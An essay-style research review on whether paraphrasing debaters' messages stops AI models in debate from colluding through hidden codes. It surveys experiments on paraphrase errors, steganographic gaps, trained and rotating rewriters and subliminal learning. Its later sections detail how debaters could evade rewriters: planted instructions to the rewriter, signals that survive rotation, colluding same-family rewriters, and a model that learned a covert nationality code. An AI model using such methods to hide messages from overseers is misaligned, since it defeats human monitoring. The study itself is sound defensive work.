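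Some of the errors were serious. The aggressive paraphraser turned "12 years" into "a decade and a half" and replaced $11,457 with "more than $11,000". It changed one applicant's annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, which made them twelve times as large. The same summary still correctly stated that the applicant's yearly earnings exceeded expenses by $9,658. In a debate, Bob could attack that contradiction as though Alice had written it.

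The damage came with the heavier rewriting. Between 68% and 84% of the word pairs in the aggressive paraphraser's summaries were new, compared with 27% to 54% for the mild one. There are few accurate ways to write "annual expenses", and a rewriter that has to avoid the obvious one may pick a phrase that means something else. A more capable rewriter doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a study by Dineen and colleagues, a frontier model changed a fact in 45 of the 160 messages it rewrote.

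Anwar and colleagues also measured how rewriting affected decisions. They used 2,000 summaries that contained no code, so any change in accuracy had to come from damage to the content.

| Summaries | Correct decisions overall | Correct when the answer was "accept" | Correct when the answer was "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild rewriting | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive rewriting | 66% | 74% | 59% |

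Aggressive rewriting lowered overall accuracy by only three points, but the model accepted 41% of the applications it should have rejected, up from 33%. Anwar and colleagues blame vague wording, which hid warning signs such as high expenses.

A debate judge could drift the same way. If Bob's critique of a flawed proof loses its exact figures, the judge has less reason to reject the proof. A rewriter that blurred both debaters' messages equally could still favour whoever was defending an answer. *CLEAR* (2025), which evaluates how language models rewrite arguments, notes that models tend to write in a more positive tone than people do, and that a rewrite could even turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

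### How errors add up over a debate

Suppose the aggressive paraphraser also preserved 84% of debate messages, and that damage to one message was independent of damage to the others. About 65% of six-message debates would then contain at least one damaged message (1 − 0.84⁶). With the mild paraphraser's 97%, 17% would. To keep 95% of six-message debates intact, a rewriter would have to preserve about 99.1% of messages.

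Errors probably aren't independent. A debate full of figures might contain several while a simpler one contains none, so fewer debates would have errors than if errors were independent, but the worst debates would have more of them.

Many paraphrasing errors would also not change the verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares verdicts on full debates with verdicts on the same debates without the rebuttals that follow the critic's opening. The two agreed on 94.1% to 99.2% of questions, depending on the models. If removing the rebuttals rarely changes the verdict, an error in one of them should usually matter even less, so a designer with limited resources should check the openings first. An error can still do more harm than an omission, because it shows the judge a false statement.

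Errors build up when a rewriter processes the same text repeatedly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then tried to answer ten factual questions about each. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of at least 5.7% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and some of the prompts asked for a humorous version, which makes distortion more likely. Still, the program running a debate should rewrite each message once and store the result, instead of rewriting the whole transcript before every turn.

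### When the work depends on exact messages

The largest reported loss comes from a cooperative task. In ChatDev, a team of agents develops software by exchanging messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report how well such teams built five games, with and without a paraphraser altering their messages, in ten attempts at each game. A context-aware version of the paraphraser also saw the context of each message.

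| Rewriting | Passed | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Context-aware paraphrasing | 3 | 14 | 33 |

The pass rate fell from 30% to 8% with plain paraphrasing and to 6% with context-aware paraphrasing. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but the difference between the two methods, four passes versus three, is too small to be meaningful. A game called Painter accounts for much of the fall. The teams passed it seven times without rewriting, never with plain paraphrasing and once with context-aware paraphrasing. On the other four games, passes fell from 8 out of 40 to 4 and 2, respectively. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider the trade-off unacceptable because some covert channels also survived the paraphrasing.

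Rewriting would probably harm a debate in prose less than it harms ChatDev. Agents that write software together have to use the same names and formats throughout, and one mismatch can break a program, whereas a judge can still understand a clumsy sentence. A debate about code would have much the same weakness as ChatDev.

Paraphrasing did less harm in older experiments on single answers. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt found that it lowered performance by 8% on open-ended questions and hardly at all on mathematics problems. But they scored the mathematics answers only on how good the reasoning looked, not on whether the final answer was correct, so a paraphrase that broke a step but read smoothly might not have lowered the score.

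They also foresaw that rewriting could do more damage to arguments if the strongest model that can be trusted as a rewriter becomes much less capable than the debaters. It would then have to restate arguments it can't follow, without knowing which words it can change without altering the meaning.

### Why an unchanged score proves little

Anthropic's test for encoded reasoning, described earlier, found almost no loss from paraphrasing. Anthropic took 10,000 correct chains of thought on math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. It then trained one copy of a model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and the two scored about the same on MATH, a set of competition problems.

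That suggests the paraphrases kept most of what a model needed to learn. But Anthropic had left out roughly 10% of the chains because the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original, and some of the worst rewrites may have been among them. The paraphraser also followed rules for standardizing the text, and some of its changes would be very damaging in a debate. Where the original model said it was overcomplicating a problem, the paraphrase read "This is wrong," which Bob would quote as an admission of error.

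Equal scores don't rule out a code, because the code might survive paraphrasing. Anwar and colleagues add that a copy might fail to learn the code from its examples. Both copies would then do equally well without it, even if the original model had relied on it. A lower score for the copy trained on paraphrases could simply mean that an unfamiliar style is harder to learn.

A rewriter can even be trained to keep the score unchanged. Anwar and colleagues did this with a small model that paraphrased chains of thought about coin flips, in which code words such as "Sun" and "East" stood for heads. They rewarded the model for narrowing the gap between the receiver, which had the code, and the sentinel, which didn't, and penalized it when the receiver's answer changed. It learned to make the hidden content readable to the sentinel while preserving it for the receiver. That would help an overseer,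 but in a debate Bob would still receive the signal.

A change of format alone can lower a score. In an exploratory run, Anthropic asked its model to divide its reasoning into labelled blocks, with no paraphrasing, and accuracy on MATH fell by 7%. A fair test of rewriting in debates would therefore need a control group whose messages had the new format but the original wording. It should also give the debaters time to adapt to the rewriter.

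### Which debater loses more

A rewriter that treats both debaters alike can still harm one more than the other. Changing one symbol can ruin a case that depends on an exact proof, a line of code or a quotation, while a debater who relies on jargon and a confident tone loses only those. Dishonest debaters can also be precise. One might cite a false figure to four decimal places, and a rewriter that rounds it may hide the error.

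In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much style affects verdicts by generating debates about detective stories with known culprits. In each manipulated debate, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or anchoring (giving a favourable point early to influence how judges interpret what follows). Across 369 human judges, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each was too uncertain to establish an effect separately. Ordinary style may matter less, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that swayed at least one model judge.

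Neutral rewriting could remove the jargon and shorten the text. An accurate rewriter would keep the fallacies, because they are part of the reasoning, and would keep the anchoring unless it reordered the points. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so if the rewriter removed the signs of manipulation but kept the bad argument, more judges might accept it.

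Layout is easier to neutralize, and model judges are particularly sensitive to it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five model judges preferred the version of a text with headings, lists and similar formatting 73% to 97% of the time, while humans preferred it 57% of the time. Putting both debaters' messages into the same layout would remove that advantage without changing any facts.

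There is also evidence that an argument's content affects how persuasive it is. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, the same model argued both sides of a legal case, and giving only one side the original arguments made a small difference to the outcome. In the detective debates, participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but an aggressive paraphraser tends to blur details of physical evidence.

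Suppose only the dishonest debater uses style to manipulate the judge, and rewriting removes the full 8.6-point advantage. Suppose also that the honest debater's case depends on one message, which the rewriter damages 16% of the time. The honest debater still gains overall if a damaged message lowers its chance of winning by less than about 54 percentage points. If the rewriter damaged the message only 3% of the time, the damage would lower the honest debater's overall chance of winning by at most 3 points, but a rewriter that changes so little would probably leave more of the manipulation in place. This calculation is rough because the figures come from very different tasks, and the real trade-off could be quite different.

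No known experiment tests whether style-neutral rewriting makes a debate judge more accurate. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports the nearest result, from a test in which two model judges read logs of AI agents at work and tried to identify the step that contained the error. Another model paraphrased the reasoning at that step in 285 logs. The judges' accuracy barely changed, from 61.1% to 62.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 58.6% to 58.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, though a fall of two or three points is within the margins of error. The test also changed only one step in each log, whereas a debate rewriter would change everything the judge reads, and nobody had written the logs to persuade.

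### Letting debaters correct a bad paraphrase

Alice knows best what she meant, so letting her reject faulty rewrites of her message could catch mistakes, but it would also let her signal through her choice of which versions to reject.

Suppose the rewriter picks "so" or "hence" at random, which would normally remove any signal in that word, but Alice may reject one version of each message. She wants Bob to read "so". Half the time the first version contains it, and she accepts. Otherwise she pretends to have found an error, and the second version contains "so" half the time. Bob therefore reads the intended word 75% of the time, which gives him 0.19 bits. In the earlier example with a shared bonus of 0.4, that is just enough to reach the threshold for staying silent.

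If Alice may reject three versions, Bob reads the intended word 94% of the time and gets 0.66 bits. With *v* rejections, she can choose among at most *v* + 1 versions, so she can add at most log₂(*v* + 1) bits per message, whatever code she uses. A rewriter that puts every message into a fixed form avoids this leak, because a second attempt produces the same text.

The designer could also require Alice to name the sentence and the type of error, and have a checker compare the rewrite with the stored original and correct only real mistakes. Alice could then no longer invent errors, but she could still choose which real ones to report. If a message contained *e* errors, that choice could carry up to *e* bits, though with a good rewriter *e* would usually be zero.

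If the checker can confirm errors, though, it might as well look for them itself, which takes the choice away from Alice. A simple program that compared figures would have caught the change from $11,457 to "more than $11,000". It would have missed the change from annual to monthly expenses, because the number stayed the same. It could also have raised false alarms whenever the aggressive paraphraser correctly spelled out a number. A language model could compare the meaning instead, but it would also make mistakes.

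Another option is to copy all figures, quotations and code exactly. This protects the debater who depends on them most, but it also preserves anything hidden in them, such as a signal in unneeded decimal places.

Alice could instead complain in her next turn. Her complaint would go through the rewriter like any other message, so it would not open a new path to Bob. But it would use up part of her word limit, and by then Bob might already have attacked the mistake. A losing debater could also make an error and blame the rewriter. The program could settle such disputes by checking the stored original and telling the judge only whether the complaint was justified. Even then, Alice could use her choice of whether to complain as a signal.

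### Time and money

Roger and Greenblatt calculated that, at October 2023 rates, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output would add only 5% to the price but 50% to the time. GPT-3.5 was much cheaper than GPT-4 but only about twice as fast, and it could not start until GPT-4 had finished. No comparable figures seem to exist for current models, so a designer would have to calculate them from current prices and speeds.

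Rewriting causes a smaller relative delay when the debater reasons privately and the rewriter processes only the message. Suppose a debater writes nine words of private reasoning for every word of its message, and the rewriter works twice as fast. Rewriting then adds about 5% to the writing time, compared with 50% if the debater wrote no private reasoning. If the rewriter also needs nine words of reasoning for every word it writes, rewriting again adds 50%.

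The aggressive paraphraser also made the "employment" and "job" summaries 32% longer on average. In a debate, the added length would make a message more work to read and could push it over its word limit.

Rewriting takes more work during training, because the rewriter has to process every alternative response before the judge can score it. In the Gemini debate training described earlier, the judge voted eight times on each answer, so one rewrite per response would add relatively few calls. But each call would have to produce a whole message, and every rejected rewrite would require another call. Checking the content after each rewrite would add yet another call and delay the opponent's turn.

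## Context-aware paraphrasers and how they can be exploited

A plain paraphraser is given only the message it is rewriting, so it has no way to identify which details the argument needs and must keep them all. A context-aware paraphraser is also given the question or the debate so far, and keeps only what is relevant. For their version, Roger and Greenblatt added the question to the prompt and told GPT-3.5 to keep only the information relevant to answering it.

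Suppose Alice is attacking the test for prime numbers and adds that she first noticed the problem on a Tuesday. She could have named any of seven days, so her choice of day can carry 2.8 bits. A plain paraphraser would probably keep the day. One that knew the question could delete it, and could also replace her counterexample, 15, with 9, because either number proves the test wrong.

Sometimes the rewriter needs to see earlier arguments as well as the question. In the holiday debate, the remark that expedited passport service takes two weeks has no obvious bearing on the choice between Alaska and Bali, so a rewriter that hadn't read the objection about the passport might delete the reply to it.

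| What the rewriter sees besides the message | What it can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Drop irrelevant details and replace arbitrary examples | It may answer the question itself, or delete a reply to an earlier point |
| The debate so far | Recognize what each point replies to | Earlier turns can influence how it rewrites later ones |
| A description of a suspected code | Remove the feature that carries the code | It may remove honest content of the same kind and miss other codes |

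Extra context doesn't necessarily make rewriting less harmful. In the ChatDev experiments, context-aware paraphrasing did about as much damage as the plain kind.

### Rewriting or answering afresh?

A rewriter that knows the question could ignore Alice's message and write its own answer. That would destroy anything she had hidden in her wording, but it would also waste her ability, which is the reason for using a strong debater.

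Roger and Greenblatt checked for this on the AQUA-RAT mathematics problems, where GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's solutions with the question in view, and compared the results with four substitutes that kept GPT-4's final answer but none of its reasoning:

- the answer alone
- the answer after the same stock reasoning every time
- GPT-3.5's own reasoning with GPT-4's answer attached
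- new reasoning that GPT-3.5 wrote with GPT-4's answer as a hint

The context-aware paraphrases beat all four and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so the rewriter must have used GPT-4's reasoning. But the scores measured how good the reasoning looked. The test also covered only mathematics, because the two models were too close in quality on the open-ended questions.

A rewriter could pass this test and still repair Alice's mistakes. If it follows most of her proof but corrects one faulty step, Bob has no error to expose, and the judge credits Alice with a proof she didn't write. An experimenter could check for this by planting errors in Alice's messages and counting how many survive. A very weak rewriter would preserve errors because it didn't detect them, so the check should include errors that the rewriter can find when prompted to look for them.

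### Telling the rewriter what the code looks like

Zhou and May gave their paraphraser a description of the suspected code, which depended on whether each reasoning step anticipated a possible failure. They told this "strategy-aware" paraphraser to remove that behaviour and preserve everything else. The table compares it with their standard paraphraser on GPQA's science questions.

| Model | Whole messages recovered after standard paraphrasing | After strategy-aware paraphrasing | Bits wrong after standard paraphrasing | After strategy-aware paraphrasing |
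|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92% | 20% | 1.9% | 35% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% | 2.4% | 37% |

The chains averaged four or five steps, and about 4 bits per chain survived standard paraphrasing. If the errors after strategy-aware paraphrasing were independent and equally common in both directions, between 0.2 and 0.7 bits per chain survived. But a rewriter that deletes warnings probably turns more 1s into 0s than 0s into 1s. If all the errors were 1s turned into 0s, between 0.6 and 1.1 bits survived. In the earlier example with a shared bonus of 0.4, Bob needed only 0.19 bits to reach the threshold for staying silent.

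Zhou and May tested this defence on only one behaviour and one set of questions. They also found that a single chain could carry separate messages in three behaviours at once, although the weaker signals often had many errors. Removing one behaviour would leave the others in place. A designer who didn't know the code could tell the rewriter to remove many behaviours, but the list would soon include checking a result or stating an assumption, which honest debaters need to do. The list also wouldn't cover the signals Holland and colleagues describe, which are carried by the choice of which true arguments to make.

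### Training the rewriter

A designer can train the rewriter on its results instead of describing the code to it. Anwar and colleagues did this by rewarding a small model for narrowing the steganographic gap in coded chains of thought about coin flips. Before rewriting, the chains raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points but the sentinel's by only about 4, a normalized gap of 0.92.

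The trained rewriter almost eliminated this gap. Anwar and colleagues also trained a second rewriter to preserve answers, without training it to shrink the gap. This second rewriter did not make the chains much more useful to the sentinel.

The gap can shrink either because the sentinel learns more or because the receiver learns less. The penalty for changing the receiver's answer discouraged the second outcome, so the rewriter translated the code instead of destroying it. To prevent collusion, a designer would need a different reward, such as

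reward = F − μ·I_Bob,

where F measures fidelity to the original argument, I_Bob measures how much the rewritten message helps Bob predict Alice's secret, and μ sets the balance between them.

The judge's accuracy would be a simple choice for F, but the rewriter could then earn reward by hinting at the right answer, which would make it a third debater. Comparing the rewrite with the original message instead avoids this incentive. I_Bob is harder to calculate because the designer has to know the secret. One solution is to train on messages with planted secrets, but the rewriter might then learn to remove only the codes used to plant them.

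Research on watermarks offers some hope that training would generalize. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that anyone with the key can detect. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained paraphrasers to remove particular watermarks and found that a paraphraser trained against any one of them also worked against watermarks it had never seen. But those watermarks were fixed, whereas debaters in training could change their code in response to the paraphraser.

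### What a debater could exploit

Some details are too risky for a rewriter to change. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of an answer built around the definition of an acronym. The rewriter may not know whether the acronym is real or was invented to carry a message, and changing a real one would ruin the answer. A rewriter that sees the context can delete the acronym if it is irrelevant, but Alice can prevent this by making her argument depend on it.

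Ordinary programs can handle some of these details. For example, variable names in a proof are arbitrary, so a program can rename them in a fixed order without understanding the proof. A program can also check whether a cited work exists. Neither method helps when Alice can choose among several real names or figures.

A debater could also write instructions to the rewriter. A language model receives its own instructions and Alice's message as one stream of text, so the rewriter may follow an instruction in the message to leave a passage unchanged. Alice wouldn't have to plan this, because training could reinforce such an instruction if it happened to work. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, training similarly taught Bob to write ever longer critiques because length swayed the judge.

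To prevent this, the program running the debate can mark where the message begins and ends, and tell the rewriter to delete anything addressed to it. A check that doesn't depend on the rewriter would be safer. For example, a simple program could reject any rewrite that shares a long run of words with the original, apart from approved quotations. This would catch a rewriter that followed an instruction to copy text, but not one that followed a subtler instruction.

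Access to the transcript creates another problem, because a rewriter may use Alice's first message when it rewrites later ones. Suppose Alice's signal to Bob is the word "hence", and the rewriter removes it by changing the word to "so". If the rewriter can still see her original wording, it might write "hence" in a later message to match her style, and Bob would then receive the signal.

The designer can prevent this by showing the rewriter only the rewritten transcript. Let X be Alice's secret, Z₁ the rewritten version of her first message and Z₂ the rewritten version of Bob's reply. If Z₂ depends on X only through Z₁, which Bob has already read, then

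I(X; Z₁, Z₂) = I(X; Z₁),

so reading Z₂ tells Bob nothing more about the secret. This doesn't stop Alice from sending new information in her next message.

Alice could still use the transcript to influence how the rewriter words Bob's arguments. If she calls an unproved claim "the established lemma", a rewriter that keeps terms consistent may use the same phrase in Bob's critique, and he will appear to accept the claim he is attacking. A neutral label such as "claim 3" would avoid this, but the program would have to assign the labels before the debaters could choose their own.

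### Which model should do the rewriting?

Roger and Greenblatt thought that a rewriter too weak to reproduce a hidden code could still preserve the quality of the answers, because paraphrasing is often easier than answering. But a weak rewriter may also misunderstand the argument or miss a signal that Bob can detect.

A stronger rewriter would understand more of both the argument and any code hidden in it. When Anwar and colleagues made a sentinel reason for longer about the coded coin flips, it worked out more often which word stood for heads, and the gap shrank as it did. A stronger rewriter could therefore delete a code that a weaker one would miss. It could also pass the hidden message on, because it mistook the message for part of the argument or shared the debaters' goal.

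Using a copy of the debaters' model as the rewriter would be especially risky. In the earlier examples, Alice and Bob value the bonus from joint silence, but each may also gain by exposing the other. The copy has no debate to win. If it values the same outcome, it loses nothing by helping the signal through unless someone detects it. It could also guess the code as easily as Bob could.

A copy used as the paraphraser can also add signals of its own. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded inaccurate paraphrases and any that contained words associated with dolphins, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases.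 When the sentences criticized dolphins, the difference was still 18 points.

The effect was smaller for eagles, at 11 to 13 points, and weak or uncertain for three other animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers with Llama-3.1-8B. In both experiments, the second model trained on the paraphrases. Debaters usually only read each other's messages, and Gisler and colleagues did not test whether reading alone has any effect. The results are more relevant if a developer later trains a model on rewritten debates.

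A rewriter from a different model family, chosen so that it won't share the debaters' habits, might remove signals that only copies of the debaters would understand, but no known experiment tests this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden preferences of the kind Gisler and colleagues studied usually fail to pass between families, but that others do pass and can survive paraphrasing by another model.

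Related models seem to have some advantage in reading each other's codes. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and found that other versions of GPT-4.1 extracted more from its encoded reasoning than versions of the newer GPT-5 did. They suggest the GPT-4.1 models may have shared habits, or the GPT-5 models may have had stricter safeguards.

Zhou and May first had each model paraphrase its own chains, then replaced three of these paraphrasers with MiMo to test the effect of using a different model. The share of messages recovered changed by at most about 9 percentage points on GPQA, but the results varied widely on the mathematics problems in MATH-500.

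| Model that wrote the chain | Messages recovered after it paraphrased its own chain | Messages recovered after MiMo paraphrased it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 47% |

Changing the rewriter's family therefore helped in one case and hurt in two. The experiment provides little evidence about private codes, because the decoder had a definition of the behaviour and MiMo could read the messages about as well as the original models. A rewriter from another family is still a sensible precaution against a shared goal, but a designer would have to measure how much hidden information it removes.

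### Who adapts last

Roger and Greenblatt assumed in their evaluation that the paraphraser "plays second", meaning it is trained only after the defender freezes the model that might be hiding messages. They therefore left out tricks that such training would defeat, including instructions aimed at the paraphraser, but they did not train a paraphraser.

Self-play against a fixed rewriter reverses this order, because the debaters can adapt to the rewriter's weaknesses and it can't respond. The rewriter's average performance is therefore a poor guide to the final risk. Suppose Alice has 500 habits of phrasing that could each carry a bit, and the rewriter removes 99% of them. It would do very well in a test on randomly chosen habits, but training could still find and reinforce one of the five that survive.

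Training reinforces only habits that earn reward. Without a shared interest such as the bonus in the earlier examples, Alice gains nothing by sending Bob an honest signal, so she is more likely to learn wording that still sways the judge after the rewriter has changed it.

Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their experiments, and they think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit such a judge unless the designer restricts them. Debaters could probably exploit a fixed paraphraser too, though perhaps less directly, because it doesn't award the points.

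Models can also develop hidden codes without being told to. Roger and Greenblatt cite CycleGAN, an image model that learned to convert one kind of picture into another and back. Its training rewarded accurate reconstruction, and it learned to hide details of the original picture in the converted one. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found that badly specified rewards could lead to hidden collusion in language models, and that paraphrasing did not fully prevent it. Some covert communication between Dineen and colleagues' agents also survived paraphrasing.

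### Retraining the rewriter

The simplest response is to restore the original training order by freezing the debaters and then training a new rewriter against their messages. This protects against the habits the debaters have already learned, as long as the developer doesn't resume training them. But it can make the arguments worse, because the debaters learned to write for the old rewriter and the new one may change different things.

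Alternatively, the designer can train both sides in turns. *RADAR* (2023) did something similar with detectors of machine-written text. A paraphraser was rewarded when its text fooled the detector, and the detector then trained on both the paraphrased text and the original. This training made the detector better at recognizing both.

For debate, the designer would train the debaters in each cycle, freeze them, and then train the rewriter on their latest messages. The final cycle should end with training the rewriter. The designer should also keep messages from earlier cycles in the rewriter's training data. Otherwise the rewriter could lose the ability to remove an old code, and the debaters could return to it.

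Repeated training still can't guarantee that no code remains. The rewriter is trained to remove only the signals that the reward detects, so a code that the designer's tests miss can survive every cycle.

### Rotating and held-out rewriters

Using several rewriters makes it harder for debaters to rely on one model's peculiarities. Suppose the program picks one of four rewriters at random for each debate, and Alice's one-bit signal survives only one of them. The other three replace it with a random bit. Bob then reads the right bit 62.5% of the time, which gives him 0.05 bits on average.

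This calculation assumes that Bob can't tell which rewriter was used. If he can, he will trust the signal in one debate out of four and ignore it in the others, which gives him 0.25 bits on average. Bob may be able to tell, because *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) found that paraphrasers have consistent biases. A model that learned these biases on one type of text could partly reconstruct the original wording of another type.

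Rotation could also push the debaters towards codes that are harder to remove. A signal that survives all four rewriters gets through four times as often as one that survives only one, so training would favour it. The most durable signals are likely to be in the content, which an accurate rewriter preserves.

A held-out rewriter, which the debaters never meet during training, is mainly useful for testing whether they have adapted to the rewriter they trained with. If far less hidden information survives the held-out rewriter than the familiar one, while the arguments remain equally accurate, the debaters have probably adapted. The designer should first compare the two rewriters on messages from before training, because Zhou and May's results show that changing the rewriter can make a large difference even without adaptation.

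A rewriter is no longer held out once the designer uses its results to choose which debaters to keep, because repeated selection can favour debaters whose signals survive that rewriter, just as training against it would. The designer could avoid this by keeping several rewriters in reserve and using each for only one decision. Anwar and colleagues similarly suggest that, when overseers measure the steganographic gap, a model would find it harder to fake a poor result if it could not identify the sentinel it faced, or if it faced several at once.

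### Penalizing text that is hard to paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that the rewriter can't easily change. They had GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each answer looked from 0 to 1, and penalized scores above 0.5. This caught obvious codes such as invented acronyms, though an encoder that checked its own answers in advance still transmitted some bits.

In debate training, Alice wouldn't need to run such a check. She would learn from the penalty what the evaluator flags, and a score of 0.49, just below the limit, would go unpenalized. A penalty that rises gradually with the score would also penalize scores like this, but she could still learn to lower her score while keeping the signal.

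The penalty would also affect honest debaters, because original proofs, technical terms and program code are hard to paraphrase. A more direct measure, which might be fairer, could have the program rewrite the same message several times, find the parts that never change, and penalize only those the argument doesn't need. Deciding which parts it needs would again require a model that understands the argument.

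Penalties can also create a shared interest between the debaters. If Alice and Bob each lose 0.1 when the evaluator notices something suspicious, both benefit from making it less observant, and their payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The designer could instead give each debater the 0.1 that the other loses. This restores the rivalry and gives both a reason to report suspicious wording, but also to make false accusations, so the evaluator should not rely on their word.

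### Shortening the debaters' memory

Debaters that learn a code by interacting need some record of their earlier interactions. Dineen and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that could communicate covertly after 60 rounds. Without any history, the receiver did little better than chance. With only the latest eight rounds, it answered more than 95% of the questions correctly. Once agents have established a code, shortening the history is therefore not enough to stop them from using it, and a designer should clear the history completely between debates.

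Each side in a debate needs to know what the other has argued. The program could replace the full history with a short summary, as in some designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed. The summary would contain fewer examples of past wording to learn from, but its writer would have the same opportunities to preserve a signal as any other rewriter.

Clearing the history does not erase what a model has learned in its weights. Dineen and colleagues' agents had fixed weights, so the history was the only place they could store what they had learned together. Debaters that learn a code during self-play will still have it at the start of every new debate.

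### Testing with readers who know the rewriter

A decoder that has seen only original messages may fail on rewritten ones even when the information is still there. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) shows that detectors trained only on unaltered text became much less accurate on paraphrased text, while those trained on text paraphrased once stayed accurate even on text paraphrased twice. Adding a second paraphraser may therefore offer little protection against a decoder trained on messages that have been paraphrased once.

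A realistic test should let the reader train on the rewriter's output:

1. Freeze the debaters and the rewriter.
2. Collect rewritten messages and record what Alice did next, such as whether she exposed Bob's error.
3. Train a fresh copy of Bob to predict that action from her rewritten message.
4. Train a reader from a different model family on the same data.
5. Compare their predictions on new debates.

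Using a fresh copy of Bob matters because the original might deliberately do badly. If both readers predict Alice's actions well, many models can extract the information, though it may be an honest part of her argument. If only the copy does well, the messages may contain something that depends on habits the debaters share. The copy may also just be the better reader, so the experimenter should first check that both readers perform equally well on ordinary messages.

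If both readers failed, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the test covers only the action the experimenter chose to predict, and a better reader might succeed.

The test also has to be repeated as training continues. Anwar and colleagues point to an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model learned to signal loan applicants' nationality in its summaries. At first it used a positive or negative tone, which other models could read. It switched to a code that gave it an advantage over an outside reader only after much more training.
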